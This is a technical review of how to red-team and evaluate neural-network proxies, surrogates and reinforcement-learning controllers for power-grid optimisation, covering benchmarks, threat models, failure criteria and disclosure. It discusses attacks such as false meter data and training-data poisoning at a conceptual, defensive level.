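# Red-teaming learned optimisation and control methods for the power grid

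## Grid optimisation and the learned methods that approximate it

Grid operators must continuously match generation to demand because the network stores almost no energy. They rely on optimisation software to choose, every few minutes, how much each generator should produce. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate that software in a fraction of the computing time, and have trained others to do some of the switching and adjusting that human operators now do. Red teaming means deliberately searching for conditions under which such a method fails, including conditions created by an adversary. This requires a definition of a wrong answer, which in grid operation comes from physics and equipment ratings.

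### What a control room decides

American grid operators use a calculation called unit commitment to decide a day ahead which generators will run and at what prices (Pandey, Almassalkhi and Chevalier, 2023, *Large-scale Grid Optimization*). On the day itself, they use a dispatch calculation to decide how much power each running generator should produce. PJM (2024), which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, runs this calculation every five minutes for conditions ten minutes ahead. Academic papers sometimes assume a slower cycle, such as the fifteen minutes in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025).

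Control-room operators have three duties, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) sets out for newcomers. They keep every line within its thermal limit, since an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. They also hold voltages in a safe range and balance generation against load. Power spreads over the network according to physical laws, so operators cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. When a line goes out of service, its flow moves at once to the remaining lines and may overload them.

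Before the software can choose anything, it needs an estimate of the grid's present state, because meters are noisy, some fail, and some places have none. The textbook method of state estimation finds the set of voltages x that minimises the sum of (zₖ − hₖ(x))² / σₖ², where zₖ is the k-th measurement, hₖ(x) is the reading that voltages x would produce on that meter, and σₖ is the meter's typical error. The software flags a reading as bad data if it is still far from its computed value after the fit, but this check misses false readings that agree with one another. PJM (2022), in its tariff, describes the result of state estimation as a consistent representation of flows on the network, which then goes into the dispatch calculation. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2019), lists the other inputs as generators' price offers, a load forecast and entries made by operators. Corrupted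 data could therefore enter at several points, and a learned replacement for the dispatch step would be exposed at all of them.

A dispatch that is safe for the grid's current state may become unsafe if equipment fails. Engineers call the loss of a line, generator or other component a contingency, and the usual standard, N-1 security, requires the grid to survive any single loss. Control rooms check this by simulation. *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* (Li and Hedman, 2019) reports that California's operator simulated about 2,200 contingencies every five minutes, and that New England's tool ran every six minutes and flagged any line that a contingency would load beyond 90% of its emergency limit.

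### The optimal power flow problem

The calculation at the centre of all this is optimal power flow (OPF): meet demand at least cost within the limits of generators, lines and voltages. Its simplified linear version, DC-OPF, underlies most electricity markets, as Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, point out. Call each connection point of the grid a bus and number the buses i. DC-OPF then chooses the generator outputs pᵢ so as to

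minimise Σᵢ cᵢ(pᵢ)

subject to four conditions:

- pᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ at every bus. Generation pᵢ minus demand dᵢ equals the sum of the flows fᵢⱼ that leave the bus for its neighbours j.
- fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ on every line. The flow depends on the difference between the voltage angles θ at the two ends, divided by the line's reactance xᵢⱼ, a measure of its opposition to alternating current.
- pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ for every generator.
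- −Fᵢⱼ ≤ fᵢⱼ ≤ Fᵢⱼ on every line, where Fᵢⱼ is the thermal limit.

The function cᵢ gives the hourly cost of producing pᵢ. Demand, costs and limits are given; outputs, angles and flows are to be found.

A grid with one line illustrates the problem. A town needs 100 MW. One generator charges 20 dollars per megawatt-hour but reaches the town through a line limited to 80 MW, and a local generator charges 50 dollars. Without the limit, the cheaper generator would supply everything for 2,000 dollars an hour. With it, the best dispatch is 80 MW from the cheaper generator and 20 MW from the local one, which costs 1,600 + 1,000 = 2,600 dollars an hour. The optimum lies exactly on the limit, which is normal in a congested grid because minimising cost fills a line as long as there is more cheap power behind it.

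AC-OPF, the full problem, drops the simplifications. It has two balance equations at every bus, one for active power, which does the useful work, and one for reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields and largely governs voltage:

pᵢ − dᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

qᵢ − eᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here V is voltage magnitude, θᵢⱼ is θᵢ − θⱼ, q and e are reactive generation and demand, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. Setting every V to its nominal value, ignoring resistance (G = 0) and replacing sin θ with θ turns the first equation into the DC version and discards the second. The DC version leaves out losses, reactive power and voltage limits, so a dispatch that satisfies DC-OPF can still leave a town with voltage outside its permitted band.

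The fuller model is harder to solve. AC-OPF is non-convex, so a blend of two acceptable dispatches may itself be unacceptable, and a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Carpentier formulated the problem in 1962. Fifty years later, *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, from the US energy regulator FERC, noted that nobody had a fast and robust way to solve it, and that one might save tens of billions of dollars a year. Without such a method, operators solve approximations of the problem.

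Accounting for contingencies makes either version of the problem larger. Security-constrained OPF applies the line limits again to the flows that would follow each listed outage, so the dispatch has to be safe both before and after the loss. In the one-line grid, losing the line would instantly cut off 80 MW, and the local generator would need that much spare capacity, ready to run.

### Optimisation proxies

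An optimisation proxy is a trained model that takes grid conditions, usually the demand at every bus, and directly returns an approximate OPF solution. Chen and colleagues argue that the proxy's speed is useful for solving large numbers of problems, since a conventional solver already handles one economic dispatch in a few seconds, easily fast enough for a five-minute cycle. To measure operating risk in real time, an operator would simulate about a thousand possible futures, each with hundreds of dispatch problems, and would want the answer within seconds.

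Suppose a proxy for the one-line grid returns 84 MW and 16 MW. This dispatch costs 1,680 + 800 = 2,480 dollars, which is less than 5% below the optimum, but it overloads the line by 5%. Another proxy might return 76 MW and 24 MW, for 2,720 dollars. Both miss the optimal cost by 120 dollars, but an operator could use only the second dispatch. The optimality gap, which is the distance from the best attainable cost as a fraction of that cost, therefore means little without a separate measure of feasibility, which is whether the solution respects every limit. Because the optimum is exactly at the line's limit, even a very accurate proxy will break the limit whenever its small error puts too much power on the line.

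However, Chen and colleagues explain that US market operators treat line limits as soft, so the model may exceed a limit but incurs a high penalty for each megawatt over. In the example, replacing local power with cheap power saves 30 dollars per megawatt, so any penalty above that brings the optimum back to exactly 80 MW. A cost score reveals the overload only if it includes these penalties as well as fuel.

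Designers of proxies have three main ways of dealing with limits. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss, so that the network learns from cost plus a weight λ times the squared violation. Let g be the output of the cheap generator. The cost is 5,000 − 30g, and the penalised loss is

5,000 − 30g + λ(g − 80)² for g above 80,

which is smallest at g = 80 + 15/λ. With λ = 3.75 the minimum falls at 84 MW, so the bad answer above is precisely what this training would aim for. Raising λ to 150 shrinks the overload to 0.1 MW without removing it, and very large weights tend to make training unstable or the answers needlessly expensive. Some designs adjust the weights as training proceeds, by a method called Lagrangian duality. *Spatial Network Decomposition for Fast and Scalable AC-OPF Learning* (2021), which takes that route, concedes that probably no setting of the network's parameters would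 satisfy every AC-OPF constraint. Penalties lower the number and size of violations, and a user still has to check each answer.

The second approach repairs the network's answer after prediction. Its best-known form is *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), short for deep constraint completion and correction. The network predicts only some of the variables, and completion solves the equations for the rest. For example, given g, the local generator must produce 100 − g, so power balances by construction. Correction then reduces violations of the inequality limits by taking small steps down the gradient of the squared violation. If each step removes a fifth of the overload, an initial excess of 4 MW falls to about 1.3 MW after five steps and 0.4 MW after ten. Donti and colleagues used ten steps in their simpler tests and five for AC-OPF. For linear constraints the procedure provably converges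 in the limit, but a fixed number of steps may end before it has converged.

DC3's AC-OPF test, on a 57-bus grid, produced real results like the 84 MW answer. On 3 of 100 test cases, DC3 returned costs below the optimum, by as much as 5.5%, which the paper attributes to slight constraint violations. When the penalty term was removed from training, the average cost was 3.11, about 18% below the solver's optimal 3.81, with large violations of both balance and limits. DC3's good feasibility scores also need qualifying, because *Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) lists it among the methods that leave out line limits altogether, and a correction step can only repair violations of the limits it includes.

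Chen and colleagues offer a different repair, E2ELR, which scales all generators up or down in proportion until supply meets demand. It uses a closed formula to guarantee balance, generator limits and reserve requirements, but treats line limits as soft constraints. It would leave outputs of 84 and 16 MW unchanged, since they already meet the 100 MW of demand.

The third approach makes an infeasible answer impossible to produce. *Learning to Solve Optimization Problems with Hard Linear Constraints* (Li, Kolouri and Mohammadi, 2022) does this with a method called LOOP-LC. The network outputs a point in a box, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula (a gauge map) stretches the box onto the set of feasible dispatches. The formula requires one point strictly inside that set. If both generators in the example can run anywhere from 0 to 100 MW, the feasible values of g run from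 0 to 80. Using the midpoint, 40, as the interior point gives the map g = 40 + 40v, where v is the network's output. At v = 1 the dispatch is optimal, and at v = 0.9 it is 76 MW, which is safe but more expensive. No v between −1 and 1 gives an infeasible value such as 84 MW, so the network's errors can only raise the cost.

The guarantee holds only if the constraints are convex, the feasible set is bounded, and an interior point is available for every case. Chen and colleagues consider these conditions restrictive. Full AC-OPF is not convex, so the guarantee does not cover it. An interior point may also not exist when the grid is under strain. If the local generator's capacity is cut to 20 MW, for example, the only feasible dispatch is 80 and 20 MW, a single point with no interior for the method to map onto. Li and colleagues find the interior point by solving a small linear program for each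 case and leave very large grids to future work.

They also compared the approaches on DC-OPF for a 200-bus test grid. The table's second column gives the distance between the proxy's dispatch and the optimal one, relative to the size of the optimal dispatch, so it is not the cost gap used above.

| Method | Distance from optimum | Average violation | Time per case (ms) | Conventional calculation still needed |
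|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0.16 | A check of every answer, and a repair or full solve when it fails |
| DC3 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.80 | The same check; for AC-OPF, also an equation solver during completion |
| LOOP-LC | 0.002 | 0 | 0.76 | A small linear program beforehand, to find the interior point |
| Projection | 0.002 | 0 | 221 | A second optimisation after the prediction |
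| Standard solver (Matpower) | 0 | 0 | 290 | None: it is the conventional method |

Projection, the fourth row, finds the feasible dispatch nearest to an ordinary network's output, which takes nearly as long as solving the original problem. The figures favour LOOP-LC, but the test was small, with 200 cases, half of them used for training, and each load varying by 10%. The LOOP-LC time excludes finding the interior point, and DC3 ran under a similar time budget, which limited its correction steps.

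Some newer work combines proxy and solver. Chehade and Zhu build a network whose layers are the iterations of a standard optimisation algorithm, with only the step sizes learned. Its DC-OPF answer is guaranteed to be optimal and feasible only once the iterations converge, and again only if a strictly interior point exists. The network also accepts the grid's layout as an input, whereas most proxies learn one layout and become unreliable when a line goes out. This matters for both N-1 security and maintenance. According to Chen and colleagues, layouts and running generators change roughly every hour, so a proxy tied to one configuration needs frequent retraining on fresh data.

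### Power-flow surrogates

A power-flow calculation solves a narrower problem than OPF. It takes the injections (what every generator and load puts into or takes out of the grid) as given and computes the resulting voltages and line flows. Conventional software solves the AC equations iteratively, usually with Newton's method. A power-flow surrogate is a neural network trained to predict the result in one pass. It doesn't choose a dispatch, so it has no optimality gap, and the relevant measure is the error in its voltages and flows. It is well suited to screening, where an operator or planner wants to check thousands of hypothetical cases quickly. Its most dangerous error is predicting that a line will stay within its limit when it would be overloaded.

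One system can combine features of a proxy and a surrogate. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs of AC-OPF proxy. One predicts generator settings and passes them to a conventional power-flow solver, which restores exact balance but uses up much of the time saved. The other predicts the voltage at every bus and calculates all flows from those voltages with simple algebra, so it needs no solver. The second design is still a proxy, since its voltages imply a dispatch, but it has a surrogate's characteristic weakness: the predicted voltages may correspond to a slightly different demand from the actual one. A generator can absorb the difference at its own bus, but a bus with only load has no way to absorb it. Giraud and colleagues warn that averaging the error over the whole grid lets surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls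 at others, so they also report it bus by bus.

### Learned controllers

Proxies and surrogates treat each moment separately, whereas a learned controller makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the conditions for the next. Most such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in a given state, to maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

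Much of this research grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. Its simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. An agent can switch a line in or out, or split a substation so that the lines meeting there no longer all connect to each other. These layout changes cost almost nothing and redirect power along other routes. An agent can also redispatch generators, which relieves congestion more directly, but the operator must then compensate producers. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and the run fails if any load or generator is cut off. Van der Sar and colleagues observe that the basic game corresponds to a grid in which nobody anticipates outages, a laxer standard than the N-1 rule used in real control rooms.

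A learned agent could also keep voltages within their allowed range by adjusting transformer settings, capacitor banks or the reactive output of solar inverters. The simulator handles this task in the RTE competitions, so an agent's score there does not measure how well it controls voltage.

The main obstacle is the number of possible moves. A grid of 36 substations allows about 65,000 layout changes at each step, and contestants cut the list down, in one case to 208. They also added rules, so most agents do nothing until a line's loading passes a threshold, and many reconnect lost lines automatically. Before acting, nearly all agents test their preferred moves using the simulator's own forecast and pick the one with the best result; van der Sar and colleagues name only one competition entry that skipped this step. Some prize-winning entries used no learning. A "learned" controller therefore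 usually combines a neural network, hand-written rules and a conventional power-flow simulation, and any of them may be at fault when it fails.

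## Standard tests and what a red team does differently

Developers usually test a trained model by measuring its average error on cases left out of training. For an optimisation proxy, they generate thousands of grid conditions, solve each one with conventional software, train on most of the solved cases and test on the rest. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training set. But the same random procedure generates both sets, so a good score shows only that the model handles more cases of the same sort.

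### Held-out cases and shared benchmarks

Real operating data are scarce because regulations restrict what grid operators may publish. Most researchers therefore take one published snapshot of a grid and vary its loads at random. *PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) provides more than ten million OPF cases built this way, on grids of 14 to about 23,600 buses. It fixes an 80/20 split between training and testing so that teams can compare results. To make each case, it multiplies all loads by one common factor, drawn from a range 40 percentage points wide, and then varies each load separately by up to 20% either way.

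The common factor matters because independent variations cancel out. OPFData, a 2024 collection with grids of up to 13,659 buses, varies each load independently, which Klamkin and colleagues regard as its main limitation. Suppose 673 loads of equal size (one European test grid has that many) each vary independently by up to 20% either way. The standard deviation of their total is 0.2/√(3 × 673), or about 0.45%. Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023) found in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* that total demand at a utility in the eastern United States ranged about 8% either side of its mean over 24 hours. On a large grid, a proxy could therefore score very well on independently varied loads even if no training or test case resembles an ordinary evening peak.

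Scaling all loads together causes a different problem. Li, Drgona and colleagues trained proxies for 30-bus and 57-bus grids on three kinds of synthetic data, then tested them on loads that peaked at different times in different parts of the network, as real loads do. Training with the same factor for every load led to the largest constraint violations, and training with a separate factor for each load led to the smallest. These grids have so few loads that the total still varies somewhat when the factors are independent, so this result doesn't contradict the point about large grids. PGLearn's combination of common and individual factors covers both kinds of variation.

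PGLearn covers changes in grid layout less thoroughly. Its N-1 cases remove one line or one generator, whereas real operators also switch several lines at once and rearrange the connections inside substations. In one day of the utility data, a grid of roughly 20,000 buses had 46 bus splits or mergers, 137 changes of line status and more than 300 generator start-ups and shutdowns. Klamkin and colleagues also put cases without a solution into a separate file, so the standard score doesn't reflect what a model does when no feasible dispatch exists.

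For power-flow surrogates, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues built *PF∆* (2025), a harsher collection of 859,800 solved cases on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses. They remove up to two components, shuffle generator costs to produce unusual set-points, and push some cases to the point beyond which the power-flow equations have no solution. They recommend measuring the mismatch between power in and power out at each bus, and reporting the largest mismatch as well as the mean. This measure needs no reference answer, which is useful because the equations can have several solutions and a solver finds only one. However, they still pick outages at random and never add a line.

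An accurate prediction can still be infeasible. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, October 2026) compares 11 methods for DC-OPF and 12 for AC-OPF, with 1,000 held-out test cases for each of three grids. On the 300-bus DC problem, plain linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost on average but still broke network limits. Total cost is a sum across generators, so assigning output to the wrong ones can overload lines while barely changing the total.

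Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models, without retraining, on harder conditions in the 118-bus grid. Doubling the spread of the loads typically increased errors by a factor of two to three. Under heavy, congested load, the error of the best-ranked AC method, an ordinary neural network, rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. Networks trained with penalties for breaking physical limits did about as badly. This was partly because the congested case also had different operating limits, which most of the models could not account for because they received only loads as input. But operators do change limits, so a proxy that ignores them is still unsafe. Only two methods kept violations low, and both run a conventional optimisation with the new limits after the prediction. For AC-OPF on this grid, that took 564 milliseconds per case, compared with 11 for the network alone.

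The benchmark's averages can also leave out a method's failures. To score an AC-OPF answer, Liu and colleagues feed its generator settings into a power-flow calculation, and they compute error, cost and violation only where that calculation converges. On the 300-bus grid it converged for 3.3% of one method's answers, so the published averages for that method cover only those answers.

### Grids that the model has never seen

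Several groups now train one model on many grids and hope that it will work on others, so that operators won't have to retrain it whenever a grid's layout changes. *LUMINA* (2026), which includes a benchmark and a model, has a task that tests this by training a model on some networks and evaluating it on one withheld entirely from training.

In *Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems*, Memon, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on grids of 14, 30 and 57 buses and applied it without adjustment to a 118-bus grid. Its cost gap was 0.26%, smaller than the 0.80% of a version trained on the 118-bus grid itself, but its violation of the power-flow equations was larger, at 0.38 against 0.09. In two smaller transfers, the model's answers cost 3% and 4.4% less than the optimum, which is a symptom of infeasibility, so a test that measured only cost would rate the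 model highest where its answers are least usable.

Jolotia and Pareek (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*. They compared three released foundation models (large models trained on broad data for reuse elsewhere) with the fast linear approximation each would have to beat. For the *LUMINA* model, that approximation was DC-OPF. LUMINA's dispatch was five times more accurate than DC-OPF's on a grid from its training set but 17 times less accurate on an unseen grid, even though the unseen grid's size and four other measured properties were within the training range. On the unseen grid, power-flow calculations starting from the model's answer failed to converge in 78% of cases.

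They also changed familiar grids. A surrogate called GENCO, fine-tuned on the 118-bus grid, had errors up to 5.5 times larger after lines went out and up to 20 times larger after a line was added. Jolotia and Pareek give a reason, using the linear model of the grid. Write B₀ for the matrix that records how strongly the lines couple the buses. Adding a line of strength b gives

B₊ = B₀ + b a aᵀ,

where the vector a marks the buses at the line's two ends. Removing a line subtracts a term of this form. Every outage therefore makes the matrix smaller or leaves it equal, in the sense that vᵀBv does not rise for any vector v, and so does any weighted average of outages. An added line makes vᵀBv larger for some v. For two buses joined by one line of strength 1, training on outages covers strengths from 0 to 1, and a second identical line takes the strength to 2. No quantity of outage data includes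 that case, so the model has to extrapolate. The argument is only indicative for the full AC equations.

Some error measures did not reveal these failures. After Jolotia and Pareek added one short, heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, the reactive output that GridSFM's settings required of nearby generators exceeded the generators' limits by 482% of their operating range, up from 23%, but the error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%. In another test, they lengthened 12 lines of the 118-bus grid by up to ten times. *LUMINA* doesn't take line properties as input, so its answer stayed the same while the correct answer moved further from it. An operator could check the power mismatch in LUMINA's answer without knowing the optimum, but the mismatch stayed at 136 MW throughout and did not reflect the growing error.

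### Scores for learned controllers

Controllers need a different kind of test because each action changes what follows. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents 39 tasks, developed with grid operators and built on the Grid2Op simulator. An agent's score is its survival rate, the fraction of a simulated month that passes before some demand goes unmet or the grid splits apart. On a 14-bus grid, the best agent reached 0.99 using a rule that keeps it idle while every line is below 95% of capacity. On grids of 36 and 118 substations, no agent scored above 0.29, or about nine days. A 48-hour limit on training time probably accounts for some of that difference.

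The outages in these tasks are scheduled maintenance and random disconnections. Marchesini and colleagues call this a gap because a test of N-1 security should disconnect every component in turn, or use an adversary fitted to the agent under test. They also list synthetic data and small grids among the benchmark's limits.

The Learning to Run a Power Network contests have gone further by including an opponent, but in the 2026 edition one team exploited the opponent's fixed rules. The opponent attacked 22 lines in three regions of a 118-bus grid, favouring heavily loaded ones. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's controller, which had no learned decision rule and completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. The team had noticed that the opponent cancelled an attack whenever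 one of its target lines in that region was already out of service, so their controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 runs by the team, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed runs from 679 to 706.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure exposure to attack, not the ability to withstand it. The controller did well without the trick, but a real attacker could target another line and exploit the one left open. The researchers propose replacing the fixed opponent with adversaries that have explicit objectives, information and resources.

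### What 5,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a team runs a model on 5,000 random conditions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.06%.

A model that acts every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year, so a failure rate at the 0.06% limit would still mean about 63 failures a year. To bring the limit down to one failure a year, the team would need about 315,000 tests without a failure. If the model passed all 1,000 cases, the size of each test set in ML-OPF-Bench, the limit would be about 315 failures a year.

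Even this reading is generous, because it assumes that the year's conditions follow the same distribution as the tests, which the comparison between synthetic and real loads gives little reason to believe. Neighbouring five-minute intervals also resemble each other, so failures would tend to cluster. Sixty-three in a row would last five and a quarter hours, which is much harder for a control room to handle than 63 isolated failures. An average error hides such episodes. A model that is exact on 4,999 cases and wrong by 100% on one has a mean error of 0.02%.

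Most importantly, the calculation does not apply to inputs that someone has chosen. Suppose a proxy for the 118-bus grid, which has 99 loads, fails only when ten particular loads are all in the top tenth of their ranges. Independent random draws would produce that combination once in ten billion tries on average, but someone who can influence those loads or their readings can produce it at will. Only a proof that covers every input in a range can rule out such a case, and the error bound it certifies may be much larger than the worst error found by sampling.

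### What red teaming means

A red team deliberately searches for failures by acting as an opponent. The term comes from military exercises, but the opponent need not be human. For example, a red team can study a heatwave that coincides with the loss of a line, provided it searches for the damaging combination rather than waiting for it to arise by chance.

Benchmark organisers fix their cases in advance so that they can rank many methods on the same terms. A red team tests one model and chooses each case based on the result of the last. One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful search proves little. Neither gives a failure rate, because the cases are not chosen at random. An operator needs the benchmark to learn how the model performs on ordinary days.

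Formal verification proves that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. The proof does not cover inputs outside that range, and it usually does not cover the surrounding system, which includes the data feeds, the hand-written rules, and the operator who has two minutes to accept or reject a recommendation. A red team can examine all of these, but it cannot prove anything about the cases it did not try.

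Ordinary security testing checks for weaknesses that allow unauthorised entry, such as weak passwords, unpatched software and badly configured firewalls. A learned model also gives attackers ways to cause harm without breaking in. Load-forecasting software, for instance, may use data from an outside weather service, and research reviewed in *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) found that falsifying temperatures by only a degree could badly distort the forecast. A utility could therefore pass every test of its own network and still use a distorted forecast to dispatch its generators.

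The call to red-team grid optimisers comes from the same review. Agah and colleagues, four of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, surveyed attacks on machine learning in power systems. They found far more work on input manipulation, in which an adversary alters the data a model uses to make a decision, than on data poisoning, in which the adversary alters its training data. They attribute this to a common assumption that training is secure. Their examples of poisoned tools for grid operation were an agent that sets energy prices and a model that predicts a power plant's output; neither is a dispatch optimiser. They planned to red-team data-driven grid optimisation next, and in 2025 Agah and Mohammadi published a study with Li on poisoning such methods. The 2024 review gives no procedure for red teaming, so the outline below is a general one adapted to the physics of the grid.

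### From scope to retest

The red team and the system's owner first agree on what to test (the neural network alone, or the network with its safety rules, repair step and human supervisor), which simulator or offline copy to use, and any testing that the law requires. The choice of what to test can decide the outcome. A proxy that often overloads lines may be harmless if a conventional solver checks every answer, so testing the proxy alone would exaggerate the danger. But a test of the whole system might miss what happens when the solver runs out of time.

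The team then writes a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows, can reach and can change. Before testing starts, the team also writes down what will count as success. The criterion should specify a physical or economic quantity and a threshold, such as a line more than 5% above its rating for ten minutes, any loss of supply, or a cost more than 2% above the optimum, because "the model gave a wrong answer" is too loose. Without such a criterion, a team that finds nothing serious may be tempted to exaggerate the importance of what it did find.

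The search can take two mathematical forms, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, describe for machine learning in general. One fixes how much the adversary may change and looks for the greatest harm:

maximise v(f(x + δ), x) over all permitted changes δ.

Here x is the true state of the grid, f is the model, x + δ is what the model receives, and v measures the harm when the grid in state x follows the model's answer. In the other form, the team fixes the level of harm and searches for the smallest δ that causes it, which gives a safety margin. If the team is studying real stress rather than false data, the loads themselves have changed, so it must judge the model's answer against x + δ instead of x.

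Suppose an adversary in the one-line grid lowers the town's reported demand from 100 MW to 90 MW. A perfect proxy returns 80 MW from the cheap generator, which is the line's limit, and 10 MW from the local one, leaving the town 10 MW short. A conventional solver would do the same, so the shortfall is not attributable to the learned method. If the proxy instead returns 84 MW and 6 MW, the town is just as short, but the line is also 5% over its limit, which the solver would not have caused. A red team therefore needs to run the conventional method on the same corrupted data and attribute only the additional harm to the learned method.

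The team then has to check every suspected failure against the full AC equations, because searches often use a simplified grid model for speed, and a case that looks alarming there may turn out to be harmless. If a power-flow calculation does not converge, the model's answer may be unusable, or the solver may have failed for numerical reasons, as it tends to do close to the limit of stability. A second solver or a different starting point helps to tell which. The team should also confirm that an acceptable answer existed. Jolotia and Pareek raised demand to 10% above the highest level for which their solver could find an AC-OPF solution, and GridSFM still returned a dispatch each time. No model could have found an acceptable dispatch at that demand, so the fault to report is that GridSFM gave no warning that the problem was impossible.

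A red team's report should state the access it assumed, the limits it set, the outcome it measured and the effort it spent, including on searches that found no failures. Finding no failure in two million attempts is stronger evidence of robustness than finding none in 200. Developers can repair a model by retraining it, narrowing the conditions under which it runs, or putting a solver behind it. The solver was the only remedy that worked in Liu and colleagues' congested case. After a repair, the team should run a new search, because replaying the old failures may show only whether the developers fixed those cases. It should also rerun the ordinary benchmark, since a model can become less accurate in everyday use as it becomes more robust.

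### Who can change what

What an adversary can do depends heavily on its access, so a result for one level of access is weak evidence about another. The table groups threat models by what the adversary can access.

| Access | What the adversary may know | Limits on the change | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data: meter readings, forecasts, price offers | Anything from public information to a full copy of the model | Size of each false value, number of meters, agreement with physical laws and bad-data checks | An unsafe or expensive dispatch at a chosen moment |
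| Training data | Where the records come from, when retraining takes place, perhaps the training method | Share of records altered, size of each alteration, checks on incoming data | A lasting bias, or a failure under one chosen condition |
| The model itself | Answers to queries, or the full parameters | Number of queries; permission to read only, or to alter | A copy on which to plan other attacks, or altered decisions |
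| Other agents: neighbouring controllers, large consumers, storage owners | Their own measurements, rewards and prices | Actions that the agent may legitimately take; number of agents acting together | Congestion, higher peaks or private profit |
| Physical outages | Layout of the grid and present loading of its lines | Number, timing and duration of the outages | Overloads that spread, or loss of supply |

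The adversary's knowledge deserves a separate entry because studies differ so much on it. Researchers call an attack white-box if the adversary knows the system's inner details and black-box if the adversary must estimate them. Agah and colleagues apply these terms to knowledge of the data, while many others apply them to knowledge of the model's parameters. Testers often grant full knowledge as a precaution, because if a model withstands a thorough search by someone who knows everything, an outsider under the same limits is unlikely to do better. But a failure that took full knowledge to find is weak evidence that an outsider could find it.

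Grid studies most easily go wrong in setting limits on the attacker, because many of their methods come from research on images. An attacker can alter one pixel of a photograph and leave the rest alone, but physical laws tie meter readings together, so changing a single reading tends to create a contradiction that state estimation will flag. Zhang and colleagues add that power readings normally change slowly, so a jump looks suspicious, and that an attacker can seldom see all the inputs because the meters are spread over a wide area. They conclude that a realistic attack must escape the existing checks, be ready in time, obey physical laws and have a real effect on operation. The last condition is needed because a model can misjudge a case badly without any consequence for the grid.

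These conditions usually help the defender. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which power balance, equipment limits and bad-data detection made a learned security-assessment model harder to fool. A study that ignores these conditions will overstate the danger from false readings. They help less elsewhere in the table. For example, a large consumer who switches on a real load sends no false data, so every check will pass.

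### Independence and disclosure

The people who build grid models also run most of the published tests of them. Developers have the advantage of knowing where their model is weak, but they also choose the test cases, the metrics and when to stop. Even a careful team can reuse held-out data until it is no longer an independent test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller on 208 held-out validation scenarios to decide which mechanisms to keep. The final version scored 72.93 on those scenarios and 64.39 on the contest's sequestered set, although it completed slightly more scenarios in the sequestered set. The team has not isolated the cause of the difference, which may not be selection, but the difference would have gone unnoticed without the sequestered set.

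Outside testers need access to the models. Jolotia and Pareek list six grid models that are foundation models or close to it, but they tested only the three whose developers had released the full trained weights. Outsiders may also set up a method badly and report a failure that its developers would have avoided. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe their own implementations and that they did not tune each method exhaustively. A sensible arrangement gives the outside team full access and its own choice of attacks, and lets the developers comment on the set-up before the results are final. Few exercises of this sort have been published; the Siemens exercise on a learned controller is one.

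Disclosure can follow the custom in software security, where the finder of a flaw tells the developer and affected users privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. A grid operator can withdraw a faulty model and return to the conventional solver at once, provided that the solver is still installed and the staff still know how to use it. Retraining and retesting can then take weeks without leaving the system exposed. The published account needs to include the threat model and the measured harm so that others can judge the risk, but it can omit working attack code and the names of the lines that mattered. Using a public test grid reduces the risk of exposing a real network's weaknesses but does not remove it, because several of the standard test grids derive from real networks in France and elsewhere in Europe.

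## Mathematical guarantees on worst-case error

Unlike random testing, verification covers every input in a stated range, including those an adversary would pick. Let X be the range, for example every combination of loads in which each load lies between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Let f be the trained network, and let v(f(x), x) be the amount by which its answer to input x breaks a given limit. The verifier looks for the largest violation:

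v* = max v(f(x), x) over all x in X.

Testing every input is infeasible because a grid with 99 loads has about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations even if each load takes only its highest or lowest value. The verifier therefore has to work from the network's equations.

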